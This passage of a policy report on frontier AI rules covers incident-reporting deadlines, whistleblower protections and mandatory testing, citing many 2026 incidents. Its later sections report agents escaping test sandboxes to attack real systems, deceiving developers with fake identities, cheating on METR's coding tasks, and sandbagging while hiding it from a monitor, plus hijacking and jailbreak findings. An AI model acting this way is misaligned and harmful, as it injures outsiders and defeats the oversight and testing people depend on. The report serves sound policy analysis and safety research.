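| Anthropic draft bill | Possibly, if the agent subverted OpenAI's controls | 16 August to 15 September, using the June framework's 15 days | 3 July |

OpenAI's notice would have missed the 72-hour, five-day and seven-day deadlines no matter which day in August the company learned of the access. It would have met a 15-day deadline only if the company learned of the access on 26 August or later.

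Cutting the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours brings the report forward by only 12 days, much less than the 44 to 74 days that passed before OpenAI knew there was anything to report. If the deadline runs from discovery, this period doesn't count, and a company with poor monitoring gets more time than one that watches its agents closely. If it ran from the event instead, OpenAI would have broken the rule however quickly it reported, because every deadline in the last column expired at least four weeks before the company knew of the access.

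US health-privacy rules offer a compromise by treating a data breach as discovered on the first day that an organization knew of it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. None of the AI rules in the table has an equivalent clause. The "reasonable belief" standard in New York's law and the FRONTIER Act starts the reporting period before a company is certain, but only once it has learned the relevant facts. The standard also does not specify whose knowledge counts, which matters in a case like Hugging Face, where some staff saw warning signs before OpenAI's leaders did.

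None of the US rules would have required OpenAI to notify Australia. California's statute allows the state to share incident reports with its legislature, governor and agencies, and with the federal government, but does not mention foreign governments or victims.

### What governments hope to learn

One argument for reporting is that no single company can see patterns across the industry. Business Today lists several kinds of recent failure: agents probing online platforms, test models escaping isolated environments, and coding agents running destructive commands on live data. A developer that has one such failure may treat it as a mistake specific to its own systems. A government office that received similar reports from three developers could look for a common cause and warn the others.

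The second argument for reporting duties is that they could give victims early warning. Ordinary data-breach laws mostly place the duty to notify on the organization that holds the data, which may not know that anyone has been inside its systems. The developer has the agent's logs and may be the only party able to say what the agent opened. The argument is sound, but a confidential report to California or federal officials helps a victim only if an official passes the warning on. A rule meant to protect victims would require the developer to notify them directly.

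Supporters also point to older reporting systems such as NASA's, which has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and other aviation workers in the United States since 1976. NASA removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that the violator reports within ten days. The near-miss clause in Moran's bill follows similar reasoning, since an accident that only luck prevented can expose the same weakness as one that happened. Anonymity would be much harder to provide in AI because there are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with many thousands of pilots, and readers might easily guess which company a report described.

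Cybersecurity law is a closer model. A 2022 federal statute requires operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred, the same standard as in the FRONTIER Act. Such systems take a long time to build. The responsible agency missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule, which had to define which companies and incidents the duty covered.

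### Objections and replies

A broad definition could produce more reports than officials can handle. Moran's bill would cover attempts by a model to deceive its operators, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated from the Hugging Face case. If the rate were similar in ordinary use, the bill, read literally, could require thousands of reports a week. The bill directs the Commerce Department to minimize unnecessary burden, and regulators could accept monthly totals for minor events while asking for prompt individual reports on serious ones. California's narrower definition avoids overload but would probably have missed the Medicare case. The FRONTIER Act falls between the two in breadth, although officials would still have to define loss of control.

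Duplicate reporting is a burden, particularly in the first days of an emergency, when the people writing the reports may also be trying to stop the damage. The cyber rules show how reporting requirements can multiply. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements for reporting cyber incidents, spread over 22 agencies. Both state laws offer a way to reduce duplication. California's emergency office may designate a federal rule that is at least as strict, and a developer that follows it need not report separately to the state. New York's new office may also approve federal standards as an alternative, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

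Federal bills could instead override the state duties, as the original FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both would. After safety advocates criticized the draft, Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state law, which it called "not precise enough", according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

A more serious objection is that reporting duties may discourage companies from looking for problems. If finding an incident triggers a reporting deadline and creates evidence for a lawsuit, companies have a reason to monitor less closely. Moran's bill is meant to remove part of this incentive. Courts could not admit a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and governments could not use the information in it to regulate or punish that developer, except to enforce the reporting duty itself or to respond to a danger.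 Investigators could still prove the underlying facts from independent sources. Under this rule, California's Attorney General could have used a subpoena to establish how often OpenAI lost control of its agents, but could not have taken the number from a report that OpenAI had filed. The protection encourages candour, but it makes investigators do extra work to establish facts that the government already has on file.

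Whistleblowers can expose an incident that a company has failed to report. Under SB 53, once an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a punishment, the employer has the unusually heavy burden of proving by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Courts can award attorney's fees and order temporary relief, which stays in force during an appeal. Large developers must give employees who report through the internal channel monthly updates on the investigation. They must also share disclosures with their officers and directors every quarter, except with anyone accused in the disclosure.

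These protections cover only staff who work on critical safety risks, and only when they report a violation of SB 53 or a catastrophic danger. An engineer who revealed something like the Medicare access might meet neither condition, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of other legal violations.

Gluck notes that New York's act has no whistleblower clause. The June predecessor of the FRONTIER Act included employee protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan mentions none in its summary of the current bill. Baker Botts lists whistleblower protection among the duties in Anthropic's draft. The EU's general whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act.

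The last objection is that incident reports could leak and show attackers which safeguards fail and how. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. California exempts the reports from its public-records law. The FRONTIER Act would limit access to staff with a specific need to know, though state attorneys general could opt in to receive copies. Moran's bill would require the Commerce Department to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of each report, within 48 hours if the danger was imminent or ongoing.

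Secrecy also reduces what the public learns. The FRONTIER Act would keep individual reports confidential, so the public might learn of an event like the July escape from OpenAI's test environment only through an anonymized annual summary. Representative Erin Houchin supports the bill, but in a statement released by the Office of Rep. Obernolte she called the escape "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

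### First results and plans for wider reporting

No official count exists yet of incidents filed under SB 53. California's emergency office must produce its first annual report from 1 January 2027, using anonymized and combined information. The statute does not require the office to say what action it took. A low number in that report would be hard to interpret, because most losses of control injure nobody and therefore do not count as incidents under the law. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI alone told the Attorney General's office of more than 80 losses of control during testing. New York has no filings to count because its law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The FRONTIER Act would require a first federal summary by January 2028.

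Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, who don't say what new events would trigger a report. It would also add disclosure duties for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that largely builds its own successors. Because her version would override only weaker state laws, developers might have to report to several governments unless the states accepted the federal report. House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to gather information from industry and intelligence contacts when an AI system malfunctions and advise Congress on how to respond. The caucus would depend on those contacts' cooperation, while a reporting law would require developers to provide information.

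In its response to its AI review in November, Australia accepted that officials should consider reporting deadlines for incidents involving agents, but it set none. Mills describes proposed AI Standards legislation that would require frontier companies operating in the country to notify the government rapidly of incidents. Parliament has not passed it, and Mills does not define an incident or specify a number of days. Such a duty would close the gap that the Medicare case exposed in the American rules, because the developer would have to report to the country where the harm occurred. To cover that case, however, the law would have to include unauthorized access that injures nobody. To shorten the 84-day delay substantially, it would also have to require developers to monitor their agents well enough to notice incidents.

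## Mandatory red-teaming and external testing

Publication and reporting rules require developers to disclose what they already know about their models, while testing mandates are meant to uncover what developers may not know. Lawmakers use "testing" for several different activities, and a bill's effect depends on which of them it requires.

Red-teaming is the search for ways to make a system fail so that someone can fix the faults. The name comes from military exercises in which some officers played the enemy. A red-teamer might spend a week trying to get a chatbot to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, for instance by splitting the request into many innocent-looking questions.

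A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, usually by giving it a fixed list of tasks and counting how many it completes. ExploitGym, the benchmark in the Hugging Face case, is an example.

An audit checks whether a company does what its own plan or the law requires. An auditor might list the tests that a developer's safety framework requires for a high-risk model and ask to see the records, possibly without ever running the model.

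External testing is done by people who do not work for the developer, and may include red-teaming, capability evaluations or both. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses the broader term "third-party assessment", which also includes audits, so two bills that call for third-party assessment may require quite different work.

### The choices in a testing law

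A testing law has to settle who tests, at what stage, with what access and against what standard.

Officials with security clearances can compare a model's answers with classified knowledge of weapons. Private evaluators may know more about how models behave, but they depend on developers for access and often for income. Government institutes also test models, though only when a company gives them access. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) therefore goes too far in saying that safety claims still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select.

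Testing can happen before a company's own staff use a model, before its release, or after release. Testing before internal use matters most for agents, which can do damage as soon as an employee gives them software tools. Testing after release can cover model updates and newly discovered attacks.

Testers' access ranges from the public interface to nearly everything an employee sees. Through the public interface, testers can look for ways around the safeguards but cannot easily tell what the model would do without them. They can see this by using a version with the safeguards switched off. With the weights, testers can also retrain the model, as someone who stole the weights might. Employee-level access adds internal messages, logs and training records, which show how the company responds to warnings.

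The standard may be a fixed limit set by government or the developer's own framework. There may also be no standard, in which case the tester reports findings without passing or failing the model. A weak standard can be worse than none if companies use a pass to reassure customers or judges. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than people.

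### Proposals and laws that require testing

Under Senator Cantwell's framework, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, would write measurable standards for systems that could cause a catastrophe. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, those standards must address dangers including AI-enabled cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and agents that escape secure test environments. Government officials and private experts would then test covered models continuously, in addition to the independent audit before release.

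In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a Democratic committee aide said that testing whether a model can help with biological or nuclear weapons, for example, might need national-security experts, while a private tester might be suited to checking whether agents deceive their operators or escape. The framework differs markedly from a bill Cantwell co-sponsored earlier in the year, which called for voluntary testing standards. It does not specify how it would be enforced, though the aide mentioned civil or criminal penalties.

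Representative Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before its first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, according to MeriTalk. Gottheimer accepts that private testers can help developers but says they lack the capacity and clearances to replace a government review.

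The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would put the Energy Department, which oversees the nuclear-weapons laboratories, in charge of testing. The department would have 90 days to set up a program offering standardized and classified tests, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part. They would also have to supply materials on request, potentially including code, weights and training data, according to PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists a fine of at least $1 million a day for non-compliance.

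The bill bars developers from deploying a model unless they take part in the program, but it sets no score that the model must reach. The department would use what it learned to advise Congress each year on permanent federal oversight. A 2026 draft from Sen. Blackburn's office also includes an "advanced artificial intelligence evaluation program" and an obligation to participate.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed on 30 November 2026 that government agencies or licensed outsiders carry out mandatory tests. Risk assessments would cover a company's internal training and use of models as well as their release, according to the Greek news site Infocom. He also called for evaluators to have access similar to that of employees, and for developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic itself plans to try a 14-day wait. The company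 already works with embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would cost it less than it would cost a rival without them.

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods and to conduct and document "adversarial testing", or red-teaming. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. It lets developers run the tests themselves, but signatories to the Code of Practice must also use independent external evaluators unless a model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process, or an early search finds nobody qualified. Since August 2026, the AI Office has also been able to evaluate models itself and to demand access to them, including to source code.

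Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would license private organizations to assess companies' practices, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

### Voluntary testing

Most government testing in the United States and Britain depends on the developer's consent. CAISI has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, and that specialists from other agencies can join the tests. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded by the British government in 2023, also tests models by agreement before and after release, and has no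 statutory power to demand access to them.

The White House added a second American channel with Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order told agencies to set up a voluntary framework for the secure deployment of frontier models, according to the consultancy ML Strategies. A group led by the NSA designed the framework, and developers may give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the administration decided to keep the framework secret. The order rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance.

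New York has started the country's first state-run program for testing AI models, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. More than 80 scientists will contribute to a center at Binghamton University, using computers from Empire AI, a $500 million public-private partnership. The center can study only what companies make public, so it cannot study unreleased models.

| Arrangement | Who tests | Stage | Access | Standard | Legal force |
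|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cantwell framework | Government and private experts | Continuous, with an audit before release | Not specified | NIST standards | Principles only |
| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer) | NSA | Before release or a substantially modified deployment | Model, plus training, safety-test and deployment information | NSA recommendations | Bill |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Energy Department | Before deployment | Code, weights and training data on request | No passing score | Bill |
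| Amodei proposal | Agencies or licensed outsiders | Internal training and use, and release | Employee-level for embedded evaluators | Limits that tie capabilities to safeguards | Proposal |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developer, usually with outside evaluators; AI Office | Before and after release | AI Office can demand access, including source code | State-of-the-art methods; developer's own risk limits | Act binding, Code voluntary |
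| CAISI agreements | CAISI and other agencies | Before and after release | Often with safeguards reduced or removed | No pass mark | Voluntary |
| UK AISI agreements | UK AISI | Before and after release | Varies by agreement | No pass mark | Voluntary |
| White House framework | Group led by NSA | Up to 30 days before release | Details secret | Secret | Voluntary |
| New York center | University scientists | After release | Public material only | None | No duty on developers |

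### Do companies test too little?

Supporters of a mandate argue that developers have reason to test less than the public would want, that outside testers find dangerous faults the developers' own staff miss, and that they find these faults early enough for someone to act. The case for a mandate depends on all three claims. If developers already tested thoroughly, or outsiders found nothing new, the extra tests would mostly add cost.

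Like other safety spending, testing benefits people who don't pay for it, so developers have too little incentive to do it. A bad result can also delay a product or become evidence in a lawsuit. Hatheway (2026) adds in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that outsiders are poorly placed to do the testing that developers skip. Private owners hold nearly 80 per cent of global AI computing power, and nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into industry.

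Hatheway compares AI with medicine, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets the framework for clinical trials. The comparison supports outside standards more than outside testers, because drug companies organize and pay for most trials of their own products, while the FDA can reject a trial's design and judges the results.

The leading developers test extensively, at least for dangers they have already identified, as OpenAI did with ExploitGym. In April 2026 Anthropic held its Mythos model back from general release because of its hacking ability and briefed senior officials on it (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). Developers' plans for finding dangers nobody has identified are much weaker, as SaferAI's grades showed.

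Gottheimer grants that "good actors" cooperated with the government after Mythos, but he does not trust that this will always be the norm. He sees the mandate as mainly for careless companies, or for careful ones that come under pressure. This makes the incentive argument more plausible, because it does not assume that every developer is cutting corners. But it also means that lawmakers can learn little about how a reluctant company would behave from the good record of those now under voluntary agreements.

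### What outside testers have found

The clearest documented case is CAISI's testing of ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product from July 2025 that can operate a web browser and other software for its user. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws. OpenAI's engineers at first believed that other protections made the flaws impossible to exploit. CAISI then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker manipulates the agent into following their instructions, and got past the protections about half the time.

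An attacker could have used the method to take over computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI published this account in September 2025. It is strong evidence for the claim about outsiders because OpenAI's own staff had considered the flaws and judged them harmless.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that its testers found a "universal jailbreak", a method that defeats a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests, in every system they tested. Anthropic says that one such discovery led it to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing a single flaw. The institute also compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about ten minutes to break the earlier model's safeguards and more than seven hours to break the later model's. Repeated outside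 attacks may have contributed to that improvement, though companies were also strengthening their safeguards for their own reasons.

Other outside tests have confirmed what the developer already knew. In 2025 Apollo Research, a private evaluator, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against deploying it, even inside the company, because it deceived people so often in pursuit of its goals. Anthropic wrote that the findings largely matched its own observations. The test still had some value because it gave the public a second opinion.

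These cases come mostly from voluntary collaborations, and both sides had reason to publicize successes. CAISI has published few of its evaluations, so outsiders cannot tell how often it finds something new. The cases show that outside testers sometimes catch serious faults, but not how often compulsory tests would. The Center for Democracy and Technology also cautions that evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intend.

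External testing does not always happen before release. Apollo tested Claude Opus 4 early enough for Anthropic to change the model before releasing it. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT agent but attacked the product after its release, so real attackers could already have exploited the flaws it found. OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day. A software flaw can be fixed quickly, but a model's tendency to deceive may require further training, and a tester who finds it in the last month before release may only be able to recommend a delay. Hatheway argues that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight, and the mandates differ widely in what officials could do after a bad result.

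### Objections and replies

The government may not have enough qualified testers. CAISI lacks the staff and computing power of the big technology companies, Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Gold. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill provides no new funding for the Energy Department's program, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025). Under Gottheimer's bill, a model may go on sale unreviewed once the deadline passes, so a shortage of testers could defeat the purpose of the review.

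Supporters can reply that only a handful of companies train frontier models and that CAISI completed its 40 evaluations with the staff it had. Congress could also fund testing by charging developers fees. The FDA has used fees from drug makers to hire reviewers since 1992. Fees would solve the shortage of computing power sooner than the shortage of people, since experienced testers can earn more at the companies they would be testing.

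Testing can also expose secrets. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would let officials request weights and training data, and every additional copy gives thieves another target. But most tests do not require a copy. A developer can keep the weights on its own machines and let testers use a version with the safeguards removed. Outsiders can also work on the developer's premises, as METR did at OpenAI. Anthropic has promised its embedded evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. These arrangements reduce the risk of leaks but make evaluators somewhat less independent, because the developer owns the equipment they use and can withdraw their access, although a law could prohibit it from doing so.

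Delay is a drawback even when the review goes well. Gottheimer's bill could delay a release by up to 60 days, and could do so again whenever a developer substantially modified the model. If the Commerce Department defined "substantial" too broadly, a developer might have to wait weeks to deploy a safety improvement. A narrower definition would allow developers to make urgent repairs, such as OpenAI's one-day fix, without that wait. Developers could also shorten the wait by giving officials access to the model before finishing their own tests.

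Trump has argued that strict rules could slow American progress and help China close the gap. According to Infocom, Amodei responds that tighter export controls on chips would preserve the American lead and give companies time to be careful. His argument holds only if Congress adopts the controls and they work. A single review lasting a month or two seems unlikely to decide which country leads, but the delays from repeated reviews would add up.

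The danger of political misuse is harder to dismiss. De Mooy writes that in the eight weeks after the June order, the government reviewed models informally and without published criteria, and that companies probably cooperated because resisting would have been worse for them. During that time, an export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI restricted its rollout of GPT-5.6 for two weeks. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that if the process is secret, people will suspect that political connections decide which companies get approval.

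De Mooy accepts that reviews before release are reasonable in principle, and she proposes published thresholds, fixed time limits and clear outcomes. She points out that the government has for decades published which encryption strengths and computer speeds its export controls cover, while keeping its assessment methods classified. The objection is therefore strongest against the present voluntary arrangement, in which officials have influence over companies but few published rules. A statute could limit that influence, but it would also create a legal barrier to release, which the June order expressly avoids, and a hostile administration could abuse the power to block releases. Gottheimer's time limit would restrain the NSA somewhat, but a company would struggle to challenge a recommendation based on classified evidence.

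### The July tests

The Hugging Face attack happened during a test, which complicates the argument for testing. Rules that apply only before release, such as Gottheimer's bill and the White House framework, also would not have covered the unreleased research model that caused most of the trouble.

The EU AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill forbids deployment without participation, so it would not have stopped OpenAI from using the model internally, although officials might have been able to request information about it. New York's center could not have examined it. CAISI can test unreleased models and had an agreement with OpenAI throughout the period, but OpenAI could choose which models to submit.

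Cantwell's framework identifies the right danger, agents that escape secure test environments. It is unclear whether the framework would have covered OpenAI's test, because the bill has not been written. Amodei's is the only proposal that clearly extends to internal use.

Even then, an outside capability evaluation would have added little. It would have shown that the model was good at breaking into computers, and OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure that ability. The failures were in the isolation of the test environment and the company's response to warnings.

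Evaluators with employee-level access might have done better. OpenAI's staff saw some of the early warnings but did not connect them. An outsider whose only job was to watch for such warnings might have connected them, if the company had given that person access to its incident records. METR's investigators later reconstructed much of what happened within days, but they already knew that an attack had taken place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, committed to embedded evaluators only in September.

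A testing mandate could also create more opportunities for such an escape. Officials and private evaluators often need a version of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed to find out what it can do, and OpenAI ran its agents this way in July. If several organizations had to test every frontier model, each would need an isolated environment more secure than the one that failed at OpenAI. Inspecting OpenAI's test servers in July would probably have been more useful than evaluating the model again. A testing law should therefore regulate the test site as well as the model, by limiting network connections, requiring someone to monitor the agents, and giving that person authority to stop the run.

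## What a test can and cannot show

Every testing mandate assumes that a model's test results predict what will happen once people use it. Testers measure what a model can do and also how it tends to behave, such as whether an agent given a hard task will attack a computer that its instructions place off limits.

Even a clear result can be hard to apply outside the test. On 1 December 2026, UK AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built as its hardest hacking test. The models started without login details and had to take control of the company's research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September, succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

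The result shows that the two newer models can break into a small, well-protected network without human help, but not that criminals could use them to do so, because UK AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and no security team was defending the network. A router error also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). However, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

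### Weak tests understate ability

A model may fail a test because the tester spent too little on it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took more than 15 hours and cost $168. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A tester with a spending cap of $40 a run would probably have recorded 12 failures. UK AISI found more generally in mid-2026 that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable agents appear and how fast the field seems to be advancing.

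A test result can also depend on how refusals are scored. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical laboratory knowledge needed to create a biological threat. OpenAI's warning threshold was 80 per cent. Astra scored 63 per cent if its refusals counted as wrong and 90 per cent if they counted as right. OpenAI used the higher figure as a cautious upper limit. A law with a numerical threshold would have to specify how to count refusals, or require developers to supply a version of the model that does not refuse.

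Experts can also underestimate a flaw if they stop testing too soon. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI's team at first thought the flaws it had found in ChatGPT agent were useless to attackers, until further work showed otherwise.

These errors matter more once a law attaches consequences to the score. A developer could keep a model below a danger threshold by giving it less time, fewer tools or a smaller budget during the test.

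### When a model recognizes a test

Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI published an experiment on whether this affects how models behave. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to avoid covert actions such as lying or secretly breaking rules, and then ran them through 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. The rate of covert actions by o3 fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and further experiments showed that recognising this reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests.

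Thinking that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic built simulations to find out why its models had attacked real organizations during hacking exercises earlier in 2026. In every run where a model took a severely harmful action, it had described the situation as at least partly fake. A regulator therefore cannot correct a test score by a fixed margin on the assumption that a model always behaves better in a test than in use.

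A model that recognized a capability test could also deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to do this on 400 questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide it from an automated monitor that read its reasoning. Accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. The monitor caught less than 11 per cent of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment shows that it can hide deliberate errors but not whether it would do so unprompted.

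Good test results can be hard to interpret. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and took some reassurance from OpenAI having noticed. METR wrote that it might worry more if future models showed much less of this behaviour, because they could have learned to avoid detection. It added that ordinary testing before release cannot settle whether they have, and that doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems. This supports Amodei's proposal for employee-level access.

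### Cheating and tests that become too easy

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much cheating can distort a measurement. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It then estimates the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Sol often exploited faults in the test or used forbidden methods. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, and its estimate depended on how it scored those attempts.

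| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but this outside check relied partly on other test scores supplied by OpenAI, the model's developer. In July, UK AISI reported that it too had found cheating, in all its evaluations of hacking ability.

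Tests also become too easy. Once every new model passes, the results no longer show which model is more dangerous or how far its abilities extend. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the four tests it uses to decide whether a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon. Some harder tests remain. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private security-testing company Irregular, found that Astra did not solve most of the company's medium and hard challenges and solved none in the top category.

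A statute that named particular tests could be out of date within a year. Congress could let an agency replace the tests, but developers would then be less certain which standard they had to meet.

### Rare failures and small samples

Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of its uses. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent test runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually look for the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent. That value is approximately 3/*n*, an approximation known as the rule of three.

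If 300 runs show no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, or up to 1,000 failures in 100,000 uses. Lowering that limit to one failure in 10,000 uses would take 30,000 runs without a failure, which would cost about $5 million at the median price of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy.

Serious failures can be very rare. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking evaluations in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet. It found six runs in which a model had broken into real systems, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 300 transcripts would have had little more than a 1 per cent chance of including any of them. The search missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a seventh run among them.

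The rule of three also assumes that test runs resemble ordinary use, which is often the weaker part of the argument. After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that a model could solve only by going outside its permitted limits. Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 per cent of runs respectively. Anthropic cautions that these rates are probably inflated, because the automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour.

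A failure that was very rare across all of Anthropic's evaluations was common in one kind of situation. Anthropic had never tested such a situation before release, so running the existing tests thousands more times would not have helped. Its audits also gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

### Dangers that testers have found

Most of these problems cause testers to miss dangers, so they are a weaker reason to doubt a danger that testers do find. For example, UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release to see whether it would attack software outside the scope of its task. The institute ran the test in a simulation with no connection to live systems, with the filters that normally block hacking switched off.

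Astra completed a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker plants malicious code in software that others will install, in 29.2 per cent of runs. The figure was 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Astra still occasionally completed attacks after UK AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope.

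The institute said the main limitation of its results was recognition of the simulation. It concluded only that Astra might "possibly" attempt the same thing elsewhere, and noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block it. The 29.2 per cent rate comes from one simulated situation with those safeguards removed, so it is weak evidence of how often customers would see such an attack.

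OpenAI's own testing had produced more favourable results. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The two results are compatible because a model can behave better than its predecessor in everyday coding and worse in a hacking exercise. UK AISI had used information from earlier incidents to look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's everyday tasks were less likely to provoke. This is a practical reason to require outside testers even when a developer already runs tens of thousands of tests. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its system card to stress that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

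### When a test causes the harm

In several cases in 2026, including the Hugging Face break-in, models under test attacked outsiders. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents, all in hacking exercises built by the same partner. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions also did not say which systems were in scope.

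In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library most Python programmers install software from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with a similar name, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated system and stopped after identifying it as real. In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to quit, but a fault in the test software kept it running. It tried to quit seven more times and eventually gained administrator access to a stranger's computer.

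UK AISI had a similar incident. In July it ran 122 hacking exercises with seven models and gave them internet access so that they could download tools. Agents went beyond their task in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and in one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to win the maintainer's approval, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that investigators found no real-world harm, but that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow.

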